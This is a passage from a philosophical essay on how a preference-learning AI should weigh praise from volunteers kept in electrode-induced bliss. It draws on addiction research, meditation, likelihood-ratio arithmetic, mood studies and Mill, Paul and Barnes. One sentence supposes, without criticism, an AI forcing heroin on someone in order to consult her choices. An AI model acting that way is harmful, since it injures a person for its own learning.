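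The philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu defend addicted people's choices without assuming such foresight. On their liberal account, addictive desires are strong desires for pleasure, of the same kind as other appetites. They argue that we don't know whether an addicted person values anything more than satisfying these desires, or whether she lacks autonomy when she satisfies them. Calling her choices a symptom may only express our disapproval of them.

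Addicted people respond to reasons. Melrose, Hsu and Monterosso (2015), in *Neuroeconomic Perspectives on the Potent but Inconsistent Motivations Characteristic of Addiction*, note that a few dollars a day for passing drug tests helps many of them abstain. They also imagine a smoker who is trying to quit and has an assassin following him, with orders to shoot if he ever lights another cigarette. Melrose and colleagues see no point at which the brain switches from normal motivation to addiction.

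Addicted people can resist their desires, but a desire can distort a choice without being irresistible. Robinson and Berridge compare addiction to starvation. A starving person may resist food once or several times, but few can do so every time. Hunger changes what she chooses rather than overruling her choice. *Addiction*, a 2013 article on choice and compulsion, likewise defends the idea that addictive behaviour can be compulsive without an irresistible desire.

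The liberal account, which treats addictive desires as desires for pleasure, also has trouble explaining why Lamb's four volunteers would press a lever thousands of times for a dose that gave them no pleasure they could report. The account is more useful as a warning against assuming that every addicted person secretly wants to stop. Some do and say so, like the woman who begged others to keep her stimulator from her, but others may not.

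This dispute arises in practice when doctors prescribe heroin to treat addiction. In trials with people whose addiction had resisted other treatment, those given heroin had better physical and mental health and committed less street crime than those given methadone. Critics doubt that people addicted to heroin can freely consent to treatment with it. The health results don't depend on whether patients consented freely, so they are better evidence that the treatment helped than patients' eagerness to enrol. But the trials compared heroin with methadone, so they can't show that patients are better off than if they had never been addicted.

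The economists Bernheim and Rangel propose treating only some of an addicted person's choices as evidence of her preferences. In their model, cues such as a familiar street corner can put her into a "hot" mode, in which she takes the drug whatever her underlying preferences are. In the "cold" mode, she considers all the alternatives and their consequences, including the chance that her current choice will trigger the hot mode later. Since her choices in the hot mode don't depend on her preferences, a preference learner should learn only from those she makes in the cold mode.

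They discard hot choices because they argue that addictive substances disrupt how the brain forecasts pleasure and so cause strong, mistaken impulses, not because they disapprove of drugs. If that is correct, the AI has a principled way to decide which of a person's choices to trust. This would be especially useful if the AI could create the addiction itself, for instance by forcing heroin on someone and then consulting her choices.

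The buprenorphine prices show a problem with discarding choices made in a hot state. Craving is the obvious candidate for the hot state, so the AI would discard the $60 and the $75 and keep the $35. But by Badger's account, the $35 came from people who failed to appreciate how they would feel in five days. In Bernheim and Rangel's model, a person in a cold state allows for her hot moments when she plans. Real people seem to do this badly, so the calmer judgments the AI keeps would contain a mistake of their own.

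It is also unclear whether bliss is a hot state. In the model, a state is hot if the person would make the same choice whatever she preferred, so strong feeling alone doesn't qualify. The engineers could test this by offering volunteers money, or a visit from a friend, in return for pausing the bliss for an hour. A volunteer who refuses small offers but accepts large ones is still weighing the offer against the hour of bliss. One who refuses every offer may have stopped weighing them, or may just value the hour very highly.

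### Bliss that people do not crave

Addiction may be the wrong comparison if people can feel intense pleasure without craving it. Some meditators describe something like this in jhana, a set of states of deep absorption in the Buddhist tradition that people reach by holding their attention on one thing, usually the breath. The bliss comes from training rather than an electrode, but like induced bliss, it doesn't depend on anything good happening in the person's life.

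The practitioners in *The Spiral of Attention, Arousal, and Release* focused on the breath or on an inner light that appears as concentration deepens. They said that concentration brings joy and calm, which in turn make it easier to concentrate. The early stages can be full of rapture, although an observer would see only someone sitting quietly. One practitioner, Arnold, said that thoughts and images still move very fast in the deep concentration just short of absorption, or jhana, but stop in jhana itself.

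The pleasure of jhana meditation is unlike the cycle of addiction. It steadies the meditator's attention on what she is already doing, whereas craving pulls her attention toward something she lacks. In the traditional sequence of jhanas, rapture is an early stage that fades as the meditator goes deeper, and in the fourth jhana equanimity replaces even quiet happiness. People who follow this path deliberately leave its most ecstatic part behind, which is hard to imagine of someone with a strong craving.

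The limited evidence from brain research fits this description. *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness* reports scans of meditators as they passed through eight successive states. The changes in their brains occurred alongside equanimity and stable attention. The researchers also compared the scans with patterns from earlier brain studies and found a weaker association with processes related to suffering. This comparison is indirect, because one brain pattern can accompany several mental states.

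Story-like thought largely falls away in these states, so people must give many of their reports afterwards. That is an advantage over most of the electrode reports, because the meditators have returned to an ordinary state and can compare the two. They tend to judge the states favourably, and *Within‐subject reliability of brain networks during advanced meditation* suggests that some benefits of meditation, including joy and tranquillity, probably grow stronger and last longer with experience and skill.

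But the people who can describe jhana are mostly those who kept practising. Anyone who found the early stages dull or frightening probably gave up and never appeared in a study. Many practitioners also learned from teachers who told them what the states were like and why they were valuable, so their accounts may partly repeat what they were taught. Buddhist teachers have long warned students against becoming attached to jhana, which suggests that some people do crave it.

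Jhana makes it plausible that a person could be in bliss without craving it, but it doesn't show that bliss from an electrode would be like that. A meditator needs years of practice to enter the state and can leave it by letting her attention wander. When she gets up and makes dinner, others can see that she is still able to choose something other than the pleasure. A volunteer in permanent bliss might also be free of craving, but she can't demonstrate it this way because she never leaves the state.

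## Whether a report produced by the state is evidence of its value

The volunteers cannot leave permanent bliss to show that they still judge well, so the AI has to decide what their praise is worth as it stands. Someone who thinks it is worth nothing could argue as follows:

1. Induced bliss causes people to make satisfied reports.
2. It would cause them to make these reports even if it were not good.
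3. If a report is equally likely whether or not a state is good, it is no evidence that the state is good.
4. Therefore the volunteers' reports are no evidence that induced bliss is good.

Premise 3 follows from probability theory, and premise 1 is hard to deny, since the volunteers began praising the bliss once they were in it. The argument depends on premise 2, which is ambiguous. It may mean only that some people would praise the state even if it were bad. Diners who get free wine sometimes praise a bad meal, but they praise good meals more often, so their praise is still some evidence that a meal was good. The argument needs the stronger claim that people would be just as likely to praise the state if it were bad as if it were good. A hedonist will deny this if the praise comes from the pleasure.

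Whether the reports are useful evidence also depends on why the AI doubts that bliss is good. They could help if it doesn't know whether the volunteers feel pleasure or only craving. But suppose it knows exactly how they feel and is unsure only whether pleasure is what makes a life go well. Unless bliss gives people special insight into that question, they would say the same things whichever theory of well-being is true. Their praise then couldn't help the AI choose between the theories, even if the stimulation had left their judgement untouched. The calculations below therefore assume that bliss is good or bad because of something the volunteers might be able to notice.

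### Measuring the strength of a report

The likelihood ratio of a report is

L = P(report | the state is good) / P(report | the state is not good).

To update its belief, the AI multiplies the odds that the state is good by L. Suppose 90 per cent of people would praise a good state and 30 per cent would praise a bad one. L is then 3 for one satisfied report, which turns even odds into 3 to 1. If 60 per cent would praise a bad state, L is 1.5, and if 85 per cent would, it is about 1.06. L reaches 1 only at 90 per cent, where the report is no evidence. So if Premise 2 is nearly but not exactly true, the reports are still weak evidence.

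*A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability for forensic science, calculates how much a report weakens as evidence when the witness may be lying. In its example, a witness reports the colour of a ball drawn from a box, but rolls a die first and lies if it shows a six. Seeing a white ball would favour one box over another by about 13 to 1. Hearing the witness say "white" favours it by only about 4 to 1, though two such reports make up for the loss.

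Repeated reports can make up for a witness's unreliability when the errors in each report are independent. If the stimulation itself forces people to praise the bliss, all the volunteers will praise it whether or not it is valuable, so additional reports add no evidence of its value.

### Ten volunteers who all agree

An invented example shows how this affects the evidence. The AI initially gives a 50 per cent chance that the bliss is good. It also gives a 50 per cent chance that the bliss makes everyone praise it, whether it is good or bad. If the bliss does not force praise, each volunteer reports independently, with a 90 per cent chance of praising a good state and a 30 per cent chance of praising a bad one.

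Let t be the chance of forced praise. The likelihood ratio of unanimous praise from n volunteers is

L(n) = [t + (1 − t) · 0.9ⁿ] / [t + (1 − t) · 0.3ⁿ].

For ten volunteers and t = 0.5, the numerator is about 0.674 and the denominator is just over 0.5, which gives 1.35. The table compares this with what the AI would calculate if it ignored the possibility of forced praise.

| Volunteers, all satisfied | Ratio if forced praise is impossible | Ratio if its chance is 50% | Chance of forced praise after hearing them |
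|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.46 | 63% |
| 3 | 27 | 1.68 | 73% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1.35 | 85% |
| 50 | about 7 × 10²³ | 1.01 | over 99% |

Unanimous praise from three volunteers is better evidence that the bliss is good than unanimous praise from ten, and from fifty it is almost no evidence. People who speak freely seldom all agree. If the bliss were good and each volunteer, speaking freely, had a 90 per cent chance of praising it, all ten would do so only about 35 per cent of the time, and all fifty about once in 200 trials. If the bliss forced praise, they would all praise it every time. As satisfied reports accumulate without exception, the AI should therefore become more confident that the bliss forces them, and forced reports carry no information about whether it is good.

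Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police identity parades, where a witness tries to pick the culprit out of a line of people. Drawing on an earlier experiment, they assume that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one about 13 per cent. They also assume a 1 per cent chance that the police ran the parade badly, for example by choosing people who look nothing like the culprit, in which case 90 per cent of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. Starting from even odds, confidence in his guilt is highest when three witnesses all pick him, and it never reaches 95 per cent. If only one parade in 10,000 is badly run, confidence peaks at five witnesses, and ten who agree are weaker evidence than three.

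Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule in the Talmud. The Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, tried most capital cases with 23 judges, and if all of them voted to convict, the defendant went free. The Talmud's reason was that a sentence had to wait until the next day in case somebody thought of a new point for the defence. Gunn and colleagues show that the rule also makes statistical sense, because a unanimous vote from 23 judges suggests that something has gone wrong with the trial.

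### A limit that more volunteers cannot raise

However many volunteers the AI consults, unanimous praise can never be more than 1/t times as likely from a good state as from a bad one, where t is the chance that a bad state forces the praise. A bad state gets unanimous praise with a probability of at least t, and a good state with a probability of at most 1. The limit is 2 when t is 50 per cent, 10 when t is 10 per cent, and 100 when t is 1 per cent.

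In the imagined case that opened the discussion, the AI began with odds of 100 to 1 against bliss, and ten reports multiplied the odds in its favour by about 22,000. To justify that multiplier, the AI would have to be sure that the chance of forced praise was below 1 in 22,000. If that chance were 1 per cent, even a million favourable reports could bring the AI no further than even odds.

The same limit applies in cryptography. To check whether a large number is prime, a computer can run a test that a non-prime passes at most a quarter of the time. The chance that a non-prime passes 64 runs in a row is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. But Gunn and colleagues point out that a memory error may have altered the program so that every number passes. They put the chance of this at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ for a program that stays in memory for a month. That is far larger than 2⁻¹²⁸, and running the test again does not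 reduce it.

The limit assumes that a good state is as likely to force praise as a bad one. If bad states are more likely to force it, unanimous praise from a large enough group is evidence that the state is bad. For example, if a bad state has a 60 per cent chance of forcing praise and a good one has a 40 per cent chance, the ratio falls towards 0.67 as the group grows. If the two figures are reversed, the ratio approaches 1.5.

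The limit also assumes that forced reports carry no information. If the stimulation instead pushes praise up to 99 per cent for a good state and 97 per cent for a bad one, the ratio is about 1.8 for three volunteers, falls to 1.7 for ten, and climbs again to 2.8 for fifty and 7.7 for a hundred. With enough volunteers, the AI could in theory become nearly certain whether the state is good. But it would have to know that the two figures were 99 and 97, not both 98, and it cannot learn this from the reports because of the no-free-lunch theorem.

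### What one complaint would add

Suppose nine volunteers praise the bliss and the tenth says it is a disappointment. If the state forces praise from either everyone or nobody, her complaint proves that it forces praise from nobody. The other nine reports then count in full, and the ratio for the whole group is 3⁹ ÷ 7, or about 2,800, compared with only 1.35 when all ten volunteers were satisfied.

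Real distortions probably don't produce praise every time. If a state that forces praise gets it from 95 per cent of people, a single complaint is not surprising. Nine satisfied volunteers out of ten would have a ratio of about 2.2, compared with 1.6 for ten out of ten, so the complaint still strengthens the evidence for bliss, but only slightly.

The AI should also find out whether anyone is missing from the ten. If twelve people entered the bliss and the engineers left out two who were too distressed to interview, the reports were unanimous because of whom the engineers chose to count.

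The 50 per cent chance of forced praise in the example is invented, and a critic of bliss needs some reason to put it that high. Research on how ordinary moods affect people's judgements of their lives might provide one.

### What moods do to judgements of a whole life

In *Mood as Information*, Schwarz and Clore (2003) look back on two experiments they ran at the University of Illinois in 1980 and 1981. The first took place in a small, dark, soundproofed room. They told some students that the room had made other people tense and depressed, told others that it had made people elated, and told a third group nothing. The students then described a happy or sad event from their lives in detail and rated how satisfied they were with life as a whole. Students who had described a sad event gave lower ratings, but the drop was much smaller if they could attribute their mood to the room.

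In the second experiment, an interviewer telephoned students on sunny or rainy days. Students reported being less satisfied with their lives on rainy days, unless the interviewer had first asked, as an aside, what the weather was like. The original report, *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, lists 61 participants in the first experiment and 84 in the second.

Schwarz and Clore's explanation is that people judging something as large as their whole life often ask themselves how they feel about it and take their present mood as the answer. People stop doing this when something makes them doubt that their mood is relevant.

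If this is right, it weakens the defence that the volunteers know where their pleasure comes from. The students in Illinois also knew it was raining, but they corrected for it only when somebody mentioned the weather just before asking about their lives. The correction also appeared only for bad moods. Schwarz and Clore had expected this, because people look for explanations of sadness more than of happiness. A volunteer in bliss may have little urge to ask why she feels so well.

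But the experiments are much better evidence about gloom than about bliss. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) points out that students called on the first sunny days of spring were not unusually satisfied. The difference came from those called in the rain, who were unhappier than usual. So the study hardly shows that a good mood makes people overrate their lives.

Later attempts to repeat the findings have mostly failed. Simonsohn describes an Australian survey with 90,000 observations in which the weather had practically no effect on life satisfaction. He also finds the original effect too large to believe, because it was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, while the gap between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse is about 1.5.

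Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, reviews studies of mood and life satisfaction. The early ones averaged just 11 people per group and reported differences between group averages of 1 to 2.5 standard deviations (d). That is at least as large as the effect mood inductions usually have on mood itself, which makes little sense if they affect life satisfaction ratings through mood. In nine replications with five to ten times as many people, d was about 0.15. At d = 1, someone from the good-mood group would rate life higher than someone from the bad-mood group about 76 per cent of the time. At d = 0.15, this falls to 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

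Lucas also describes two other studies. One, of nearly a million Americans, found no evidence that the weather affected their satisfaction ratings. The other followed people for three months and found that their moods changed a good deal but their life satisfaction did not.

Schwarz objects that his experiments were about mistaking the source of a mood, not about the weather, and that the large surveys did not measure mood. Simonsohn agrees that the failures do not refute the underlying theory. *Affect and satisfaction time dependency* collected repeated reports of people's feelings and satisfaction, and found that the two rise and fall together to a considerable degree. But the study was correlational, so a good day at work could have improved both.

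This research suggests that an ordinary good mood distorts judgements of life only a little, so the Illinois study of rainy days doesn't justify setting the chance of forced praise at 50 per cent. But the replications also give little support to defenders of bliss, because the mood produced by a happy memory or a sunny morning is far weaker than what the volunteers feel.

### Ratings that people give during mania

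Mania, a phase of bipolar disorder, is a closer comparison. People in it are often elated, energetic and confident, while their work, finances and relationships may be falling apart. If a pleasant brain state could make people praise a life that was going badly, we should see it in mania.

*Quality of life in bipolar disorder* (Michalak, Yatham and Lam, 2005) reviewed 28 studies. In the one that best supports the critic, nurses interviewed 981 psychiatric inpatients, who rated their satisfaction with life from 1 ("terrible") to 7 ("delighted"). The 103 patients with acute mania broadly gave the highest ratings, and their satisfaction was only weakly related to how well they were functioning. In a separate study of 64 bipolar patients whose mood was normal, self-ratings agreed well with clinicians' ratings. So patients' reports may reflect their lives less closely during mania, although the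 two studies used different questionnaires.

However, the manic patients gave the highest ratings in a psychiatric ward where many of the other patients were severely depressed. In a smaller study, 16 patients in mania or its milder form, hypomania, rated their mental health lower than 30 bipolar patients in a normal mood did. In a third study, nine manic patients scored an average of 40 per cent on a questionnaire about enjoyment and satisfaction, compared with 25 per cent for depressed patients and about 83 per cent for the general population in the United States.

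Manic patients can also report high energy while saying that emotional problems interfere with their lives. Before treatment in a drug trial, 453 manic patients had average scores for energy and vitality between 76 and 80 out of 100. They also answered questions about whether emotional problems interfered with work and daily activities. A high score on these questions means little interference, and the averages were only 50 to 53.

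Mania therefore does not seem to make every patient praise it. But mania differs from pure bliss, because patients are often irritable and some also have symptoms of depression, which give them reasons to complain. The samples may also be skewed, because 31 per cent of the manic inpatients in the hospital study never completed the interview, compared with 12 per cent of those with bipolar depression. Some patients were too confused or agitated to answer, and their views might have been the most distorted.

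Bipolar patients rate mania as worse than remission, whatever they say about life while manic. According to figures in *Designing and testing of a health-economic Markov model*, they valued mania at 0.54 and remission at 0.80 on a scale where perfect health is 1.

### The brain causes ordinary contentment too

A defender of the volunteers may object that this argument would discredit everyone's reports, since all reports have physical causes. When a retired teacher says she is content with her life, her brain produced both the contentment and the sentence.

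The objection is correct about physical causes, but premise 2 depends only on whether the cause varies with the thing the person is judging. If the teacher's friends stopped visiting or her pension ran out, her brain would probably produce less contentment, and she would say so. Her report of contentment is more likely when her life is going well than when it is going badly, so its likelihood ratio is above 1. If an electrode keeps a volunteer equally satisfied whether or not her friends visit, her satisfaction is not evidence about how her friendships are going.

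There is good evidence that ordinary reports vary in this way. Lucas notes that people with low life satisfaction are at higher risk of suicidal behaviour, and that people who dislike their jobs are more likely to leave them. People's ratings of their own well-being also correlate at 0.42 with the ratings others give them. Skidelsky cites surveys in which unemployment lowers happiness by 6 points on a scale from 10 to 100, and divorce by 5.

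Reports of life satisfaction are noisy. When researchers asked people the same question about it at the beginning and end of an hour-long interview, the two answers correlated at only 0.62. But noise is a much smaller problem than answers that stay the same whatever happens, because averaging reduces noise.

Researchers also question ordinary reports that don't vary as expected. Skidelsky gives the example of Louisiana, which ranked near the top of American states for life satisfaction even though Hurricane Katrina had devastated parts of it. The economists who made the ranking checked whether the state had scored well before the storm, which it had, and warned that the people who stayed might not be typical of those who had lived there. If the AI questioned the volunteers' reports for the same reason, it would be treating the volunteers no worse than the economists treated the people of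 Louisiana.

Under this standard, some reports from people who have no electrode will also count for little. Some people are cheerful by temperament and would call their lives wonderful in almost any circumstances, so an AI assessing how their lives are going should give their praise little weight too. But if a patient on an antidepressant grieves at a funeral and is pleased by a promotion, her reports meet the standard because they vary with events, even though a drug lifted her mood.

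### Tests that could make the reports count for more

The AI can test for forced praise while the volunteers remain in bliss, for example by asking them questions with known answers. Suppose the engineers play a volunteer a piano that is badly out of tune. If the bliss makes people praise everything, there is a 95 per cent chance that she will say it sounds fine. If it doesn't, the chance is 10 per cent. She says that it is out of tune. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, this lowers the probability of forced praise from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent, and the likelihood ratio for ten satisfied reports rises from 1.35 to about 7.3.

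But this test, like the old-film test, would miss a state that makes people praise only the bliss. Suppose the AI splits its original 50 per cent into 25 per cent for a state that makes people praise everything and 25 per cent for one that makes them praise only the bliss. Correct answers about pianos can rule out only the first. No matter how many correct answers the volunteer gives, the chance that her praise of bliss is forced never falls below one third, so the ratio can never exceed 3.

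Most judgments can't be checked against a known answer, so the AI would have to compare a volunteer's opinions in bliss with her earlier ones, as in the old-film test. For comparison, *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* describes experiments in which putting people in good or bad moods had little or no effect on what they said about their working conditions, health or personality. If a volunteer in bliss now says that her old job was ideal and her bad knee never troubled her, the stimulation is doing something that ordinary good moods do not.

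Bliss could also lower a volunteer's opinion of other things. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes an experiment in which people rated their lives higher in a pleasant room than in an unpleasant one, but rated their housing lower, presumably because it looked worse by comparison. The volunteer may likewise find her former life drab because she is comparing it with bliss, so the AI should look for changes in either direction. If her opinions stay the same, that would rule out a general shift in how she rates things.

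The order of the questions also matters. Lucas describes a large American survey in which people rated their lives lower if the interviewer had just asked them about politics. Asking one question that turned their attention back to their own lives removed the effect. The AI could ask some volunteers about the stimulator first and others about their families. If the two groups then rate their lives very differently, the ratings depend partly on what the first question brought to mind.

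A volunteer who has given up her old life for bliss has reasons to say that it was worth it, and she may want to please the engineers. Hidden doses can test whether these motives explain her ratings. If her ratings follow the strength of the current from day to day when neither she nor the interviewer knows the setting, politeness, expectation and loyalty to her own decision cannot explain the pattern. This would not show that the ratings follow how good the state is, because a current that forced praise directly could also force more of it at higher settings. The method works best for small changes, because large ones would be hard to hide from her.

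The engineers could test premise 2 more directly by making the state slightly worse in a way that nobody disputes. If the volunteers agree, the engineers might use a setting on randomly chosen days that feels just as blissful but also causes mild nausea. If the volunteers rate the bliss as highly on those days as on any other, they are praising it whether or not it has got worse. If their ratings drop, the AI can largely dismiss the possibility that the state simply forces them to praise it, which the pianos and old films could not rule out. But this would show only that the volunteers notice a kind of harm they can feel.

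The AI should combine several weak tests instead of relying on one strong result. *A defense of Columbo* compares a single piece of evidence that has a likelihood ratio of ten billion with ten independent pieces that each have a ratio of ten. If any given report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, the strong piece's ratio falls to about 1,000, while the ten weak ones still have a combined ratio of about nine billion. This works only if the tests could not all fail for the same reason, so ten questions on one subject, such as pianos, would count as closer to one test than to ten.

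Finally, the AI can listen for complaints. A volunteer who complains that her soup is cold or that the interviewer is late can still form and express a negative judgement, which rules out the simplest kind of forced praise. Complaints about the stimulation itself are more useful, like that of the German patient who found 5 volts "a bit too much". The most useful complaint would be about something she has lost because of the bliss, even though the loss causes her no discomfort. She might say that she feels wonderful, but that she has stopped telephoning her sister and thinks this is a real loss. If she then adds that the bliss is worth it, the AI has much more reason to believe her than if she had said only that it was wonderful.

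## Judgements made before, during and after the state

The tests described so far check how well volunteers judge while they remain in the bliss. The AI could also compare what a volunteer says during the bliss with what she said before it and what she would say after it. These judgements may conflict, and there is a case for trusting each one over the others.

### What people know before they enter

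Before entering the bliss, a person judges it with a brain that the stimulation has never affected. She still cares about her friends, her work and her plans, so she knows what she would be giving up. She can also still refuse, and if the bliss is permanent, her opinion can't prevent a mistake after this point.

But she doesn't know what the bliss is like, and even the buprenorphine patients seemed to misjudge a craving they knew well. She may also prefer her present life simply because she is used to it.

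In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) expected most people to refuse a life on the machine. In 1989, he returned to the example and asked readers who would plug in whether their first impulse had been to refuse. He suspected that they had dismissed a sound reaction because of a theory that only experiences matter. But attachment to the familiar would produce the same impulse. We can try to separate these explanations by reversing the offer. Suppose a woman who has lived in induced bliss since birth could have an ordinary life, with friends, work, boredom and toothache. If she would refuse as firmly as most of us would refuse bliss, some of the reluctance in both cases is probably attachment to what people already have.

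### Mill's judges who know both pleasures

John Stuart Mill thought that people who have experienced two pleasures should judge which is better. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he says that if all or almost all of them prefer one, that one is more desirable. If they would not give it up for any amount of the other, it is of higher quality. Where they disagree, the majority decides. Mill uses this test to defend his claim that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, since a fool who disagrees knows only his own side of the question.

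Mill held that people who have experienced two conditions are the best judges between them. This seems at first to favour the volunteers, who have known both ordinary life and bliss. Their critics, like Mill's fool, have known only one of the two.

But Mill's judges must also be equally capable of enjoying both pleasures. He accepted that people sometimes give up intellectual pleasures for idler ones, but thought they had usually lost the capacity for the better kind. A volunteer may remember dinners with her friends well. If the electrode now keeps her equally happy whether they come or not, she can no longer feel the difference their company used to make, and she fails Mill's condition. Her critics, who have never felt the bliss, fail it too.

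The condition is easy to abuse, because anyone who dislikes a judge's preference can say that she must have lost her capacity for the alternative. The AI would need separate evidence of the loss, for example that a visit from an old friend no longer affects the volunteer's mood.

Mill's sign of a higher pleasure also has a problem. Someone might refuse to give up a pleasure for any amount of another because it is a better kind of pleasure, or because they have a severe craving for it.

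### The vampires' recommendation

In *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire, and that the change is permanent. Your friends have already become vampires, and they all say they love their new lives and you should join them. They add that you can't understand what it is like until you have done it.

Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can transform someone. It can teach her something she could not have learned otherwise, such as how a durian tastes, or it can change what she most cares about. Becoming a vampire would do both, and Paul argues that having a first child does too. People usually make large decisions by imagining each outcome and asking how much they would value it. That method fails for experiences that do both, because people cannot imagine the outcome beforehand and will have different preferences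 afterwards.

Your vampire friends' advice doesn't fully solve the problem. It shows that they like being vampires, but the bite may have given them the standards by which they judge it. Similarly, the volunteers who recommend bliss may be judging it by standards that the bliss gave them.

The vampires in Paul's story only praise their condition. Having a child changes people too, but parents complain about lost sleep, and some admit to regrets.

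Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. The volunteers may have reasoned this way when they agreed to try the bliss. Curiosity is a good reason for a trial, but a weaker one for permanent bliss. A volunteer might satisfy most of her curiosity in the first week, and she would then need another reason to stay for decades.

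### "I'll be glad I did it"

Somebody who hears the volunteers might reason, "If I enter the bliss, I'll be glad I did, so I should enter it." Elizabeth Harman examines this kind of reasoning in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009). It is often sound, as when a person who doesn't feel like going for a run goes because she knows she will be glad afterwards.

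Harman describes cases in which the prediction is true and the later gladness is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow. In one case, which comes from Parfit, a teenage girl wants to have a baby now, although she could give a child a much better start in life if she waited some years. If she goes ahead, she will love her son and be glad she had him. She may still have been wrong not to wait, even though nobody could reasonably ask her to wish she had had a different child later.

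In another case, the parents of a deaf baby are deciding whether he should have cochlear implants, which would let him hear. They can predict that if they decline, they will come to love a child whose deafness is part of who he is, and will be glad of their decision. This prediction can't settle the matter, since they would probably be just as glad if they chose the implants and came to love the child he became with them.

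Harman argues that people can reasonably prefer what they have, including the people they love, to an alternative that would have been better. A critic of bliss can use this argument without claiming that the stimulation has damaged anyone's judgement, since a clear-headed volunteer might be glad of her new life even though she made the worse choice.

The argument fits the volunteers imperfectly, because the mother is glad of a particular person, while a volunteer may be glad only of a feeling. It applies better to someone who has built a life around the bliss, perhaps by marrying another volunteer. Harman's cases do suggest a useful check, which is that the AI could ask people who turned the bliss down whether they are glad they did. If they are as glad as the volunteers, gladness doesn't show which group chose better.

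### Deferring to a belief you know you will have

Perhaps a person who knows that she will come to believe something should believe it already. Bas van Fraassen (1984) defended a rule of this kind, called Reflection, in *Belief and the Will*. For any claim A,

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r.

Here P_now and P_later are the person's degrees of confidence now and later. On the supposition that she will later be 90 per cent confident of A, she should be 90 per cent confident of it now.

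Van Fraassen supported the rule with an argument about betting. Suppose a woman is 30 per cent confident that bliss is better than ordinary life, and she knows that during the bliss she will be 90 per cent confident. A ticket pays £1 if bliss is better. She now considers 30p a fair price, so she sells the ticket to a bookmaker for that amount. During the bliss, she buys it back for 90p. She has lost 60p whether or not bliss is better, and the bookmaker could have planned this from the start.

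If Reflection had no exceptions, a volunteer who was certain the bliss would convince her should be convinced before she went in. In *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), David Christensen gave the counterexample of an imaginary drug, LSQ, that makes people confident they can fly. A woman who has just taken it, and knows what it does, can predict that she will soon be sure she can fly, but she would be foolish to believe it now for that reason.

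Christensen also answered the betting argument. A bookmaker could make a guaranteed profit from a husband and wife who disagree, by buying a bet from one and selling it to the other, but their joint loss doesn't show that either is irrational. A woman who disagrees with her own future self may be in the same position as the couple.

Deferring to a later belief makes sense if that belief will come from new evidence and sound reasoning. Bliss would give a volunteer new evidence about how it feels, but it might also alter her beliefs the way LSQ does. Suppose that before entering she thinks bliss is as likely to be good as not, and that she has a 90 per cent chance of praising it if it is good and an 85 per cent chance if it is not. Learning that she will praise it should raise her confidence that bliss is good only from 50 to about 51 per cent, even if she expects to be certain once inside.

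The AI could ask volunteers for these two estimates before they enter. A woman who says "I expect I'd praise it whatever it was worth" has given the AI a reason in advance not to rely on her praise. Her estimates might be wrong, since she has never been in the state. Christensen's example is also a poor comparison for the simplest claim she might make later, a report of how bliss feels. Being in bliss gives her excellent evidence for that claim, whereas the drug gives people no evidence that they can fly.

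### Barnes's defence of disabled people's testimony

Outsiders have often wrongly dismissed people changed by a condition. In *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes discusses disabled people who say their disability is not bad for them, or that they are glad to have it. A common reply is that they have "adaptive preferences", meaning they have lowered their hopes to fit a bad situation, as someone denied an education may stop wanting one.

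Barnes objects that this reply assumes what it is supposed to show. We can say that people have adjusted to something bad only if we already have grounds for thinking it bad. If no such grounds were required, a majority could dismiss the testimony of any minority it pitied. People who thought being gay was a misfortune could explain away the contentment of every contented gay person in the same way. Barnes thinks dismissing disabled people's testimony is unjust as well as mistaken. She also holds that disability can be bad in some respects or circumstances but does not by itself make a person worse off. One can accept her view of testimony without accepting this view of disability.

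Her argument gives the AI a serious reason to be careful about dismissing these reports. "They only say that because of the electrode" closely resembles "they only say that because they have had to adjust". In both cases, outsiders recoil from a life they have never lived, and an AI that learned its values from the majority might have learned to recoil too.

Disability and induced bliss differ in how they could affect a person's reports. Blindness or paralysed legs may change a person's plans and values, but they do not directly stimulate the parts of her brain that produce satisfaction. She also judges different parts of her life differently. She may not mind being blind, yet mind her bad back and the officials who talk to her companion instead of to her. Disabled people also disagree with one another, and some dislike their own disabilities intensely. They have many different conditions,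 so it is hard to think of one cause that could bias all their reports in the same direction. The volunteers, by contrast, have the same kind of device acting on the brain systems behind their satisfaction, and all ten agree.

Some disabilities affect mood or thinking, but people who have them can still describe their lives accurately, so the AI would have to look at the evidence in each case. Under Barnes's argument, the AI may not discount the volunteers' praise on the grounds that outsiders find the state repellent, but it may still do so on evidence about what the stimulation does.

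### Judging the state after leaving it

A person who has left the bliss can give the decoupled feedback that the corrupt-reward model requires. Nozick's original machine allowed for something similar, since every two years the user would have "ten minutes or ten hours out of the tank" to select the experiences of the next two years.

Ten minutes after leaving the tank would be a bad time to judge, because the user has just learned that the past two years were an illusion and is standing in a room full of tanks. If an electrode induced the bliss, the effects of the current might not have worn off yet. This can take up to a few hours, according to *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025), an article about patients with brain stimulators.

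Several things can distort a judgement made after the bliss ends. People in withdrawal may crave the bliss and overpraise it, and ordinary life may seem drab by contrast. Nozick observed that most of us would prefer a life that gets happier to one that gets less happy, even if the total happiness were the same. Leaving bliss is a steep drop, so a volunteer who is miserable afterwards may be reacting to the drop and not to her ordinary life. Someone who can never go back may instead console herself by deciding that the bliss was nothing special.

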